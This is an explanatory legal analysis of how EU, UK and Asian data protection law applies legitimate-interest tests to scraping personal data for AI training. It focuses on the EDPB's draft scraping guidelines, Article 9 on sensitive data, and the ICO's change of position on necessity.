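# Legitimate interest tests for web-scraped AI training data in the EU, the UK, South Korea, Japan and Singapore

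## Scraped personal data and the three-part legitimate interest test

AI developers train language and image models largely on material that software has copied from the public web. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model predicts that material well, and a recent model may go through trillions of words. Much of the text is about identifiable people, such as a witness in a local news story or someone who once asked a forum about an illness. Lawyers call this information personal data and the person it is about the data subject.

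The EU, the UK, South Korea, Japan and Singapore all have statutes on what organisations may do with personal data. The EU's is the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016)). The UK kept its own copy when it left the EU and has since amended it. Both versions place the duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which in AI training is normally the developer.

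### From a web page to a trained model

A page on a small cycling club's website might give the secretary's name, mobile number and email address, and include a news item in which someone wishes a member, by full name, a quick recovery from heart surgery. The secretary knows that the page is public, but the member may never have seen it.

A developer that scrapes the web for training data first chooses its sources. The EU's national data protection authorities issue joint guidance through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), whose *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) cover the process step by step. The guidelines are still a draft, on which the EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026. A developer can target its scraping, for instance at pages in one language or on one subject. Or it can release a crawler, a program that fetches a page, queues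 every link on it and moves on to the next, so that a short list of addresses may grow to cover a large part of the web. The EDPB worries that a developer that crawls without criteria ends up with limited knowledge of what personal data it holds. Some developers skip the crawling and download copies of the web from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation. They still have data protection duties, because in the EDPB's view the organisation that scraped the data and the developer that reuses it are in principle each responsible for their own processing.

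A developer doesn't have to find data later if it leaves that data out at this point. It can skip sites that children mainly use, sites full of financial or location data, and sites whose owners clearly oppose scraping, through either a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop machines) or robots.txt (a file that tells crawlers which pages they may fetch). These rules would not exclude the cycling club's site if its volunteers never wrote a robots.txt file, because nothing about a cycling site suggests that it contains medical news.

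Next, the scraper copies the page to the developer's storage. Copying counts as processing under the GDPR, so the developer needs a legal ground before the first download. Software then extracts the readable text, removes menus and code, and discards spam and duplicates. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents the training data of an open language model, describes reducing 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases to 9.7 billion, which would still take one person about 300 years to review at one second each.

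Because nobody reads the data, developers rely on software to remove personal data from it. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a dataset of 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) drawn from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Before releasing it, the researchers anonymised email addresses and public IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. If a club's web page gave its secretary's name, email address and mobile number and mentioned a member's heart surgery, this step would mask only the email address. Developers can search more widely. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, reports an expanded detector for identity markers from around the world and a separate classifier for sensitive content. But a name beside the words "heart surgery" is harder for software to recognise than a phone number because it has no fixed format.

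The cleaned text then goes into structured files, where the developer can still delete a line or replace a name with a placeholder. After training, as the EDPB observes, a developer cannot easily delete personal data from the model. The model may also have memorized the line, meaning that it retains the line in a way that lets someone get the model to reproduce it or detect that it was in the training data. Repetition makes memorization more likely, which is one of the reasons *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) gives for removing near-duplicate documents before training. The developer can still test the trained model for memorized personal data and block such data in its output.

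Filtering, as a safeguard, here means removing sources, pages or strings from a dataset before training, or removing personal data from a model's output after training. An opt-out is any safeguard that lets a person or website refuse the use of data without having been asked first. Examples include a robots.txt file, which crawlers obey voluntarily, and a list where people register accounts or pages that a developer should leave alone.

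### Consent and publication

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) explains in *The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models* why developers do not ask people for consent to use their scraped data. The developer has no relationship with those people, who could not have foreseen this use when they first gave their details to somebody else. Consent must also be revocable, and honouring a withdrawal could require retraining the model at great cost. The ICO also rejects four other legal bases in the UK GDPR: a contract with the data subject, a legal obligation to scrape, the protection of someone's life, and a public task. That leaves legitimate interest. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says only that the alternatives are generally less likely to apply.

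This argument depends largely on scale. In one of the EDPB's examples, a developer scrapes the past two years of discussions from a closed group of 5,000 people, including their full names and email addresses, and has to inform each of them individually. Informing people is a lighter duty than obtaining their consent, but the example shows that developers can contact some of the people whose data they scrape.

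In all five jurisdictions, personal data generally remains protected after it is published, because the law covers information about an identifiable person whether or not it is secret. Publication does change how much the developer has to do or show. In the EU and the UK, it affects what people can reasonably expect. In Singapore, it can remove the need for consent, though other duties remain. The EDPB says that people who put their own data online have not thereby consented to scraping, and that a missing robots.txt file is not consent either. The case for consent is even weaker when someone else published the data, as can happen to a club member.

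An open copyright licence does not settle whether personal data in a text may be used, because the person who grants the licence is often not the person the text describes. The Common Pile consists of public domain and openly licensed text, and its makers still filtered personal data out of parts of it.

### Purpose, necessity and balancing

Article 6(1) of the GDPR lists six legal bases, and a developer needs at least one. Point (f), legitimate interest, covers processing that is necessary for an interest of the developer or a third party, unless the data subject's interests or fundamental rights override that interest, particularly when the data subject is a child. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on this legal basis, which became final on 10 November, divide point (f) into three conditions, all of which must hold.

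The first part of the test, purpose, requires the developer to name the benefit it seeks, which must be lawful, clearly articulated and present. A chatbot that the company is building now can qualify, but a speculative future use cannot.

Under the necessity test, the developer must show that the processing serves the purpose and that no less intrusive means would reasonably achieve it just as effectively. If such means exist, the developer fails the test, however valuable its product. Because the alternative must be just as effective, a developer can concede that licensed or synthetic (software-generated) text would intrude less and still argue that a model trained on it would be worse.

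Balancing means weighing the interest against the effects on data subjects, taking into account the nature of the data and what people could reasonably expect. Safeguards can change the result, but in the EDPB's view only if they go beyond what the developer must do anyway. Keeping the dataset secure does not count, because the GDPR already requires it, but letting people object before collection starts may count. EDPB (2026) published a digest of decisions on legitimate interest from many fields besides AI. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that most of the organisations in it had trouble at the balancing stage.

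A dispute about train tickets shows how a company could pass one part of the test and fail another. The French railway company SNCF Connect made online customers state whether they were "Monsieur" or "Madame", partly so that it could address them personally. An association called Mousse complained to the French data protection authority, lost, and went to court. The case reached the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU), and its press release, *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), summarises the ruling. Wanting to send customers personalised messages is a lawful and clear interest, so the railway can pass on purpose. It has more trouble with necessity, because a greeting that suits everyone would do. The Court made that remark about a different legal basis, the contract with the customer, but it also allowed only what is strictly necessary under legitimate interest. Even if the railway passed on necessity,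 it could still fail on balancing, where the Court pointed to the risk of discrimination on grounds of gender identity. The Court left the outcome to the French judges.

The developer bears the burden of proof, because Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes the controller responsible for demonstrating compliance. Ireland's Data Protection Commission says in *Accountability obligation* that organisations, "and not data protection authorities", must show that they comply. The developer has to carry out the assessment and write it down before it starts processing the data. The club member can object on grounds relating to her own situation without proving harm, and the developer must then stop or show compelling reasons to continue.

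This arrangement has two weak points. First, the EDPB concedes that a developer may struggle to determine exactly what personal data a scraped dataset includes, and whose, and that it is "not obvious" how such a developer can meet its duty to demonstrate compliance. Second, the developer writes the assessment itself and the GDPR does not generally require it to be published, so outsiders usually learn what it contains only if a regulator asks for it.

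KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that EU governments agreed in October on a new article that would let developers rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. The article refers back to Article 6(1)(f), so the test itself would remain. This is a negotiating position, not yet law, and the European Parliament will probably not settle its own position before February 2027.

A developer that processes sensitive data must do more than pass the three-part test. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the processing of data on matters such as health, sexual orientation, ethnic origin or political opinion unless a listed exception applies, and the developer needs that exception in addition to a legal basis under Article 6. One exception covers data that the data subject has manifestly made public. It does not cover the heart surgery, because the club announced it, not the member. The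 developer also cannot rely on never having meant to collect health data. According to the ICO, intention matters only where someone could infer a sensitive fact from the data and the developer does not intend to do so. The EDPB accepts that any filter will miss some sensitive data, and it reads a Court of Justice ruling on search engines as giving limited leeway for what remains. The governments' October position would go further. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes it as including new safeguards to allow the use of sensitive data in AI training. South Korea and Japan have their own names and lists for such data.

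### Balancing tests and exemptions

A balancing test requires someone to weigh each particular use against its effects on people, whereas under an exemption the legislature has already done the weighing and the organisation only has to show that its case fits the description. The UK now has both in one article. Its version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* keeps the balancing test in point (f), and a separate ground for "recognised" legitimate interests has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. That ground has no clause about overriding interests and requires only that the processing be necessary for a purpose that meets a condition in an annex. The annex covers matters such as crime, emergencies and national security, but not AI training, so a UK developer relying on legitimate interests has to do the balancing.

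An outsider checking a developer can often establish whether the club's page was open to every visitor. It is harder to check whether the developer's interest outweighs the member's, because that is a judgment based on documents in the developer's files.

The EU, the UK and South Korea apply a balancing test to scraping for AI. The EU and the UK use the GDPR's version. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act is worded more strictly, requiring the organisation's interest to clearly take precedence over the data subject's rights. Japan and Singapore mainly use exemptions. A company in Japan can collect ordinary personal data without consent if it specifies its purpose and makes that purpose known. It needs consent to collect sensitive data or to give data to others, unless a statutory exemption applies. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act requires consent by default but exempts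 publicly available data, though the purpose must still be one that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The Act also has a legitimate interests exception with its own balancing test, but a developer whose data fits the public data exemption does not need it.

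## The European Union: legitimate interest with safeguards

The EDPB sets out its position on scraped training data in two documents. National data protection authorities had no common position on AI models, so in September 2024 the Irish authority asked the EDPB how a developer that relies on legitimate interest should justify that choice. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) explains what the authorities should examine when they investigate a developer, when a trained model counts as anonymous, and what the consequences of unlawful training are. The draft scraping guidelines of July 2026 apply the same reasoning to scraping by private organisations and address developers directly.

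The EDPB had not published a final version of the draft by early December. According to *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* (2026), a commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the draft's structure will probably stay the same, though small changes could still matter. Neither document binds the courts, which ultimately decide what the GDPR means.

### The case for the EDPB's position

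Under legitimate interest, whether scraping is lawful depends on what the developer does. A developer that avoids intrusive sites, removes contact details and lets people refuse in advance has a better case than one that takes everything, so each developer has a reason to take precautions. The EU could have a simpler rule, but requiring consent would in practice end training on the open web, and exempting anything public would leave the cycling club's member without protection, because somebody else published the news of her heart surgery.

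The EDPB also has good reason to place the test before the first download. It observes that even people who know about scraping have difficulty keeping their data away from scrapers. If they complain after training, the data is no longer easy to delete. Before training, the developer can still change its sources, filters and training method.

The harms that concern the EDPB go well beyond models leaking private details. People lose control over information that they published for another purpose, and they may stop writing freely if they feel watched. A model connected to a web search tool might help someone identify people who wrote anonymously, and a model trained on voice recordings or photographs can imitate the people in them. The EDPB also lets authorities count the benefits to data subjects themselves, and it mentions access to information and education among the rights that AI models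 may support.

The test leaves developers uncertain about how a regulator will weigh their case. The EDPB leaves most questions to a case-by-case assessment, and the draft contains only seven worked examples, four of them about legitimate interest. The governments' proposed Article 88c on AI would not remove that uncertainty, since it keeps the test.

### Which interests count

The EDPB gives three examples of interests that may qualify: developing a chatbot to assist users, developing a system that detects fraudulent content or behaviour, and improving the detection of threats to an information system. Each involves a product with a known use. Developers of general-purpose models often start training before they know how customers will use the model, so one might expect the ban on speculative interests to apply to them.

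The EDPB recommends that a developer describe the objective of developing a model, in particular whether it is commercial, public or scientific, and whether it is internal or external to the organisation. In the Opinion, the EDPB also wants authorities to expect some detail about the type of model, its expected functions and any plans to sell it. A company could probably satisfy this by stating that it is developing a language model in order to sell access to businesses. That objective excludes very little, and the broader the objective, the more data a developer can call necessary at the necessity stage.

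The interest must also be lawful, and the EDPB says that an authority may take breaches of EU copyright rules into account. A developer that copied books illegally could therefore fail the test before the authority weighed the interests of the people the books describe.

A company that passes this part of the test may still fail overall. In a case about Meta, which the EDPB cites, the Court of Justice accepted that "product improvement" could be a legitimate interest. But it doubted that this interest could override those of Meta's users, given the scale of the processing, its effect on them and the fact that they could not reasonably expect it. *Intérêt légitime et RGPD* (Wery, 2026), a Belgian lawyer's analysis of the final general guidelines on legitimate interest, reports that the EDPB now recognises commercial interests more clearly, while adding that not all legitimate interests carry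 the same weight.

### Why a narrower crawl may decide necessity

Scraped text helps to train language models, so disputes about necessity concern the alternatives. The EDPB regards the use of personal data as unnecessary if a model developed without it could achieve the purpose. Few developers of general language models could do without personal data, because ordinary writing is full of information about people.

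The EDPB suggests a more practical comparison, between a wide crawl and a narrower one. It says that narrowing the collection criteria, instead of scraping a wide part of the internet, "may be crucial" to meeting the necessity condition. Every developer has this alternative. Suppose a company wants a chatbot for questions about French tax. It could crawl the whole web or only pages from tax authorities, legal publishers and specialist forums. Both crawls would gather some personal data, but the narrower one would collect data about fewer people and would probably miss the cycling club. To defend the wider crawl, the company has to explain what the additional pages contribute.

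A company that develops a general-purpose model can more easily justify broad data collection, arguing that the model must handle questions about cycling clubs as well as tax and that variety itself improves performance. The EDPB leaves room for this argument by accepting that data minimisation, the GDPR's rule against collecting more personal data than the purpose requires, does not prohibit training on large volumes of data. It also mentions pseudonymised data, in which codes or placeholders replace direct identifiers, and synthetic data as possible ways to intrude less on privacy. But it does not specify what evidence would show that a narrower dataset produces a worse model.

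Under the EDPB's test, the alternative must be just as effective, so a developer could defend a wide crawl by showing that a narrow one would modestly reduce the model's quality. The EDPB quotes a stricter formula in a footnote to the Opinion. It comes from Advocate General Poiares Maduro, who advised the Court of Justice in a case about Germany's central register of foreign nationals. In his view, the alternative need not be the most effective one, provided that it can "perform adequately". If a court applied that standard to AI, a developer would have to show that a model trained on the narrower crawl was inadequate for its purpose, which is much harder than showing that it scored somewhat lower. An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, and the EDPB's own wording is more favourable to developers.

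### What people can reasonably expect

At the balancing stage, more sensitive or private data receive more weight. The EDPB singles out location data, financial data and data about minors, even though the special prohibition on processing data about health, religion and similar matters does not cover the first two. Scale also matters, because scraping more websites interferes with more people's privacy.

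These considerations often bear on what people can reasonably expect. According to the EDPB, a developer cannot create an expectation simply by mentioning AI training in its privacy policy. A member of a cycling club, for example, has no reason to read the privacy policy of a company she has never dealt with. The EDPB looks instead at the kind of website, how public the publication was, whether the site restricts scraping, the person's relationship with the developer, whether the person is, for example, a child or a public figure, and whether people know that their data is online at all. An article on an open blog is more public than a post that only some users of a social network can see. People who make their own data visible to everyone are generally more likely to expect others to process it.

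Examples 4 and 5 in the draft apply these factors to two platforms. In Example 4, someone uploads data to a freely accessible content-sharing platform that does not prohibit scraping and tells its users that scraping is possible. The EDPB concludes that this person can reasonably expect third parties to scrape the data to develop AI models. In Example 5, the platform uses robots.txt and a CAPTCHA and states that it does not allow the use of its users' data for AI development, so the user cannot reasonably expect such scraping.

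The two platforms differ in every relevant respect, so the examples do not show which difference decides the result. The typical small website falls between them, with no CAPTCHA, no statement about AI and perhaps no robots.txt file. The EDPB says that people may know in general that others reuse what they publish online, but cannot be taken to expect this for every purpose and every kind of data. That suggests that the platform's warning in Example 4 contributes much to the result. The club's secretary, who posted a phone number so that new members could call, could probably expect strangers to read it, but it is less clear that the secretary could expect it to be used for AI training. The member with the heart surgery has a stronger case that she could not expect this use, because she published nothing.

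The EDPB treats robots.txt as lowering people's expectation of scraping if they know that the website uses such measures. But the file is written for crawlers and visitors rarely read it, so its effect on their expectations is limited. In Example 5, the platform's plain statement to its users probably affects their expectations more than the file does.

### A voice tool that fails and a text model that passes

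Examples 6 and 7 illustrate the full balancing test. In Example 6, an organisation collects a large number of public voice recordings to develop and sell a voice-generation tool. It takes no additional measures to protect the recordings or to limit unlawful or malicious reuse. The EDPB says the organisation cannot rely on legitimate interest.

A voice can identify its owner, and a product that imitates voices can make that person appear to say things they never said. Elsewhere in the draft, the EDPB mentions the effect of deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, video or speech) on people's dignity. It also wants developers to consider how likely a harm is given the measures in place, and this organisation has none that would make impersonation less likely. The example does not rule out all voice tools. A company that protected the recordings and prevented customers from copying a real person's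 voice would have a different case.

In Example 7, the developer of a text model uses only freely accessible sources in which the data subjects have manifestly made the content public. It leaves out copyrighted material if the rights holders have objected to automated analysis. It limits memorization, restricts problematic outputs by technical or contractual means, helps people exercise their rights where it can identify them again, and names its sources in a public privacy policy. The EDPB says that in this case the balancing test "may generally be considered as met".

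Each precaution addresses a particular concern. People who published the content themselves have less reason to be surprised by its use. Limits on memorization make the model less likely to repeat their words, and the public list of sources gives them a chance to find out that the developer used their data. Respect for copyright bears mainly on whether the interest is lawful, which may explain why it appears in an example about personal data.

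An ordinary crawl could hardly meet the first condition. Software can check that a page is open to everyone, but it cannot easily determine whether everyone mentioned on the page chose to be there. The club's news item would break the condition, as would most local journalism. Example 7 therefore shows that the EDPB thinks the test can be passed, but with a dataset very different from those developers draw from Common Crawl. A developer that uses such a crawl has to make its own case, even if it takes all the other precautions.

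### Legal duties and extra safeguards

If the data subjects' interests prevail at first, a developer may add mitigating measures and repeat the balancing. Measures that the GDPR requires anyway do not count. Privacy World's *Balancing the scales* (2024), a commentary on the first version of the general guidelines, explains that the balancing test assumes the developer has already taken those measures.

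The table sets the two kinds of measure side by side, as they appear in the draft and the Opinion.

| Subject | What the developer has to do anyway | What may count as an extra |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of data and sites | Leave out unnecessary data, sites that structurally contain it, and sites that clearly oppose scraping | Leave out especially intrusive sites, pages behind a login, and publications that could expose people to abuse; limit the time period |
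| Information | Publish a notice that includes the sources, as completely as possible | Publish an updated list of scraped sites; run media campaigns; describe the datasets in more detail |
| Objection | Honour an objection based on a person's situation, unless compelling grounds prevail | Let people refuse without giving reasons, before collection starts |
| Erasure | Delete data when a ground in the GDPR applies | Delete data on request even when no such ground applies |
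| Names and contact details | Filter out recognisable formats; anonymise or pseudonymise where feasible | Replace names with placeholders or invented names during training |
| Memorization | Prevent extraction of sensitive data, if relying on the search-engine ruling discussed below | Remove duplicates and reduce the risk that the model repeats other personal data |

The distinction works well for objections and erasure, because the GDPR defines what a person can demand and it is clear when a developer offers more. The EDPB also suggests that developers leave some time between collecting a dataset and training on it, so that people can exercise their rights first, and that they let people report personal data a model has reproduced.

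The line is much less clear for the choice of data. Excluding certain categories of data or sources appears among both the minimisation measures and the extra measures, and the EDPB acknowledges that it serves both purposes. Pseudonymisation appears on three lists, as a minimisation measure where feasible, as a possible mitigating measure, and as one of the protections that a developer may adopt when it publishes a general notice instead of informing people individually. Publishing sources is similarly hard to classify, because the public notice should already list them as far as possible.

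One can preserve the distinction between required measures and additional safeguards by asking whether the developer gives up useful data. Posts from a patients' forum add nothing to a programming assistant, so minimisation requires its developer to leave them out. The same posts could be valuable for a medical chatbot, and a developer that still excluded them to protect patients would be doing more than minimisation requires. This fits the Opinion, in which the EDPB says that a measure may be legally required in some circumstances and count as an additional safeguard in others.

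The solution is awkward for general-purpose models because almost any text could help them, so almost any exclusion looks like a sacrifice. The developer with the vaguest objective would then have the fewest duties under minimisation and the most opportunities to earn credit for excluding data. A regulator could avoid this only by asking for a more exact objective or by requiring the developer to show what a category of data contributes.

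In 2024 the EDPB listed respect for robots.txt among possible mitigating measures. Its 2026 draft makes it part of minimisation, as something that a developer "should" do. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*, treats this as the main news in the document. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, had already done the same in its June 2025 recommendations on legitimate interest and scraping, which count excluding sites that object through robots.txt or a CAPTCHA among the measures expected of every developer. The CNIL also separates required measures from additional ones, and much of the EDPB's draft follows the same pattern.

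The move makes sense as policy but fits awkwardly under minimisation, which concerns how much data the purpose requires. A website owner's refusal does not make the text any less useful for training, so the objection fits more naturally under fairness or reasonable expectations. The move still matters because a developer that ignores robots.txt now has a problem before the balancing begins, and one that obeys it may receive no credit.

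The final version of the EDPB's general guidelines, from November, made this distinction less secure. According to Wery, the balancing should now take into account the guarantees that the GDPR already imposes. The summary supports this reading. The 2024 version listed "the existence of additional safeguards" among the factors to consider, while the final version has "the existence of (additional) measures". The scraping draft predates the final version and still relies on the 2024 one.

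The change may be smaller than it sounds. Even under the draft, the EDPB tells developers to estimate the likelihood of harm with the measures in place, so a filter for phone numbers reduces the estimated harm whether or not the law requires the filter. The dispute is about a developer that has done only what the law requires and has still failed the balancing test, because under the draft it must do more. On Wery's reading, its compliance counts explicitly in its favour from the start, which could prevent it from failing in some close cases. The EDPB will have to reconcile the two texts when it completes the scraping guidelines.

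### Sensitive data that gets through the filters

A developer that passes the balancing test must still comply with Article 9 of the GDPR. Taken literally, its prohibition on processing sensitive data would make large crawls unlawful. The EDPB points out that a developer often cannot tell with reasonable certainty whether it has collected such data until after the scraping, when the processing has already happened.

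The EDPB looks for a solution in *GC and Others*, a 2019 Court of Justice judgment about search engines. Four people had asked Google to remove links from the results for searches on their names. The linked pages mentioned matters such as a criminal conviction and a connection with the Church of Scientology. Google refused, the CNIL declined to intervene, and the dispute reached the Court through the French Council of State.

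The Court did not exempt search engines from the rules on sensitive data, but it held that the prohibition on processing such data applies to an operator "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". According to the EDPB's summary of the ruling, the prohibition concerns the operator only because it lists a page in the results for a person's name, and it takes effect through a check that the operator makes at that person's request. A search engine therefore does not need an Article 9 exception for each page before indexing it.

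The EDPB considers that this reasoning can be relevant to scraping for AI, though not as a general exemption. It sets four conditions. Under (a), the processing must be similar in relevant ways to that of a search engine. Under (b), any sensitive data must be incidental and residual, meaning that the developer does not intend to collect it but ends up with some despite its precautions. Under (c), it must be difficult or impossible for the developer to assess whether and how far the data includes sensitive information, and so to prevent its collection. Under (d), the developer must take measures, within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, against the dissemination of sensitive data.

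Most of the developer's tasks fall under condition d, which covers the whole life of a model. Before collection, the developer should define precise criteria, filter out sensitive data and exclude sites that structurally contain it. After collection, it should immediately delete any sensitive data it finds, and delete data on request if the person gives a plausible indication that the data is sensitive. During development, it should prevent extraction, test the model's resistance to privacy attacks and filter the system's output. Once the system is in use, the developer should monitor its output and respond immediately if sensitive data appears, for example by strengthening a filter or blocking certain prompts. In the longer term, the EDPB also wants developers to consider unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training set.

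In the heart surgery example, excluding sites would not help, because the developer did not look for health data and a cycling club's website does not structurally contain any. A filter might or might not recognise the sentence about the surgery. The member could ask the developer to delete the page from the dataset, and it should comply, but she would first need to know that the page existed, that a crawler had copied it, and which company held the copy. If the developer had already trained the model, she would have to rely mainly on output filters.

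The EDPB requires the developer to be able to demonstrate that conditions a to c are relevant to its case and that its measures are effective. This is difficult under condition c, which applies because the developer does not know what data it has. Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026), an analysis of the draft, praises the EDPB for admitting such limits but finds that it does not always adjust its requirements to them. A developer could partly address the difficulty by inspecting samples to estimate how much sensitive data remains without locating all of it. The relief would also narrow as classifiers improve, because developers could say less often that they could not have known. The EDPB appears to intend this, because it expects developers to keep up with the state of the art.

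The CNIL's 2025 recommendations apply the same judgment more simply. If a developer has taken precautions but still collects some sensitive data incidentally and residually, the CNIL does not regard the collection as unlawful in itself, although the developer must delete the data once aware of it. The EDPB reaches a similar result but is stricter, because it makes resemblance to a search engine a condition that each developer must assess for itself.

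### How far a model resembles a search engine

AI developers most resemble search engines at the crawling stage. Both use software to copy pages written by other people, at a scale that makes human review impossible. Neither usually targets sensitive information. Both can also claim to help the public find information, an interest that European courts give weight to in disputes about search results.

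After that, a search engine keeps an index in which each entry leads to an identifiable page, so the operator can remove one link without affecting the others. Training spreads the effect of a page across a model's parameters, so there is no single entry to remove. The remedy the Court relied on, a check after a request, is therefore much weaker for a model. It is also harder to request, because people can search for their own names and see the list of links, whereas a model may produce a detail about them for one prompt and not for another, without indicating its source.

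The EDPB warns that models may also infer further information about people by combining data about them with data about others. A search result sends the reader to the club's page, where the context is visible, but a chatbot could repeat the news without that context, attribute it to another person with the same name, or draw a conclusion about the member's fitness for work.

The comparison may still hold despite these differences, because the Court tied the duties to what an operator can do. Developers have more opportunities to intervene than a search engine that reacts to requests, because they select sources, clean the text before training, test the model and control the output. The same principle therefore gives developers heavier duties, which is the best defence of the EDPB's reading. That reading takes the limit on responsibility from *GC and Others* but replaces the duty to respond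 to requests with a series of preventive duties.

Condition a remains the weak point because it requires relevant similarities, and the EDPB does not say whether to compare the crawl, the training or the finished system. A developer will point to the crawl. A data subject can answer that the Court was concerned with what appears when someone searches for a person's name, and that the closest equivalent is a chatbot's answer to a question about that person. A chatbot resembles a search engine quite closely when it looks up current web pages and links to them, but that similarity comes from the search function and does little to justify the sensitive data that the model absorbed in training. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether its reasoning extends to that data.

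## The United Kingdom: proof that scraping is necessary

The UK's regulator, the ICO, asks why a developer cannot use a source other than the scraped web, whereas the EDPB mainly asks how widely the developer needs to crawl. EDPB guidance does not bind the ICO, which formed its view through its own consultation. In January 2024 it published a provisional analysis, *Generative AI first call for evidence*, and took comments until 1 March. It published the outcome that December and changed its position on necessity.

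### The last remaining legal basis

The ICO arrived at legitimate interest by elimination. Consent fails because developers have no relationship with the people they scrape. The ICO explained in the outcome that three other bases fail because the developer has no contract with these people, no law obliges it to scrape, and training a model does not protect anyone's life. Some respondents thought that public bodies could rely on the fifth basis, public task. The ICO replied that the activity must be set out in law or belong to the organisation's official role, which rules out commercial developers and makes the basis highly unlikely to suit public ones.

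The creative industries often argued for consent. The ICO answered that a creator may not be able to consent freely to a much more powerful company, and that consent in data protection law differs from permission in copyright law.

Ruling out the other lawful bases does not make legitimate interests any easier to satisfy. A developer that fails the three-part test has no other basis, at least under what the ICO calls current practices. The Law Society, the professional body for solicitors in England and Wales, agreed in its *Call for evidence response* that the other bases were unlikely to be available. It thought a developer could in principle pass the test if technical and organisational measures limited how people used the model.

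### From presumed necessity to a duty to explain

In January 2024 the ICO described necessity as a factual question and largely answered it in developers' favour. It understood that most generative AI training was possible only with the volume of data that large-scale scraping provides. It saw little evidence that developers could use smaller, proprietary databases instead, though it invited views on this. A developer could have relied on that passage to show necessity and then turned to the balancing test.

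Respondents disagreed about whether scraping is necessary. Technology companies said they needed so much text that they could not train generative models without scraped data, and that varied data made models more accurate and less biased. Many respondents from the creative industries said scraping failed the necessity test because developers could license datasets directly from publishers.

The ICO concluded that whether scraping is necessary "is not a settled issue". It had received evidence of other ways to collect training data. For example, some publishers collect personal data directly from people and license it transparently. The ICO now expects developers to show why the available alternatives are unsuitable.

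The ICO changed its January analysis because of evidence that alternatives to scraping exist, not because of the mix of respondents. For this part of the consultation, it reported 77 responses from organisations and 16 from members of the public, a total of 93, but it also counted 31 survey responses and 47 emails, which makes 78. The creative industries sent 18 responses, law firms nine, and the technology sector and trade or membership bodies eight each. Of the survey responses, 19 (61%) agreed with the January analysis, and the ICO gave no such figure for the emails. Publishers and developers both had money at stake, since publishers sell licences and developers would have to buy them.

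The new position may be weaker in practice than on paper. The ICO encourages developers to look for other sources "where possible" and says they should explain why they cannot use them. It does not say how much worse a model would have to be before an alternative counted as unsuitable. A company could write that licensed text is too scarce and narrow, and the ICO would need its own evidence to disagree.

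The ICO also says developers should define all of their purposes and justify each type of data they collect, a demand that may be harder to meet. A company building a general assistant might easily defend scraping encyclopedias and technical manuals, but it would also have to explain what it gains from patients' forums or a cycling club's news pages. The purpose must be specific enough to allow that assessment, even for a model with many later uses.

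### Licensed and synthetic data

The ICO's example of licensed data shows that developers can get personal data from some publishers without scraping. It does not show how much such data exists or how well a model trained on it alone would perform. A licence helps with privacy only if the publisher told people that it would license their data. A publisher whose contributors sign up and submit work can do this. But a local newspaper that licensed its archive would pass on the names of witnesses and accident victims who never dealt with it, and the developer would still have to justify using those names.

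Synthetic data avoids collecting new data about people. Various respondents raised it, but the ICO considers it an open question how far developers can rely on it for large amounts of training data. Developers usually generate synthetic text with a language model, and if that model was trained on scraped pages, the new model still depends indirectly on scraping. The older model may also reproduce personal data it memorized.

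### Models trained on openly licensed text

"The Common Pile v0.1" (2025) reports a more direct test, in which two language models were trained on eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. Comma v0.1-1T trained on one trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on two trillion. Each has seven billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Both performed about as well as the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing.

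This result weakens the argument that developers need unrestricted scraping to get enough data, because the researchers reached that level without it. A company that wanted a small model for a limited task would find it harder to justify a claim that it needed the whole web.

A developer that defines its purpose as building a leading general-purpose model can still argue that openly licensed text is a less effective alternative to scraping. Llama 1 and Llama 2 date from 2023, and models have improved greatly since. JoyAI-LLM Flash used about ten times as many tokens as the larger Comma run. The Comma results do not show that openly licensed text could supply that much material or produce a model that competes with the best.

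That argument rests partly on how well models trained on openly licensed text perform at the largest scale, and the companies with enough computing power to test this benefit from leaving the question open. Smaller experiments could still help a regulator. A developer could train two small models whose training data differs only in whether it includes a given category of scraped pages, then report the difference in scores. The ICO has not asked for this, but it would provide evidence about particular data rather than a general explanation.

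In any case, the Common Pile is an imperfect alternative for data protection. It includes openly licensed pages taken from Common Crawl, so it reduces scraping but doesn't end it. Plenty of openly licensed material also contains personal information, including Wikipedia biographies, parliamentary debates and program code with the programmer's email address in it. If the cycling club put a Creative Commons licence on its website, the news of the member's heart surgery would be openly licensed but would still be information about her health.

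A developer that uses only such text has a stronger argument on copyright and perhaps on necessity, but it still has to pass the balancing test.

### Why invisibility counts against the developer

The ICO calls scraping for AI "invisible processing" because the people whose data is collected do not know about it. People who do not know that a company holds their data cannot ask for a copy, object to its use or request its deletion. The ICO's list of high-risk activities includes invisible processing and the use of innovative technology, and training on scraped data involves both. The developer must therefore carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and how to reduce them.

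In its January analysis the ICO separated this loss of control, which begins with collection, from harms that arise when people use the finished model, such as false statements about a person and phishing emails tailored to their targets. The December outcome added financial harm. In the ICO's example, a fashion model could lose income if a generative model used her personal data to create an avatar that replaced her in a show.

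Respondents from the technology sector cited societal benefit in favour of scraping. Several argued that all generative AI is innovative and that innovation is inherently good for society. The ICO rejected the claim that innovation is inherently good, because some innovative systems produce harmful deepfakes or leak personal information. A developer therefore has to show the likely benefits of its own model.

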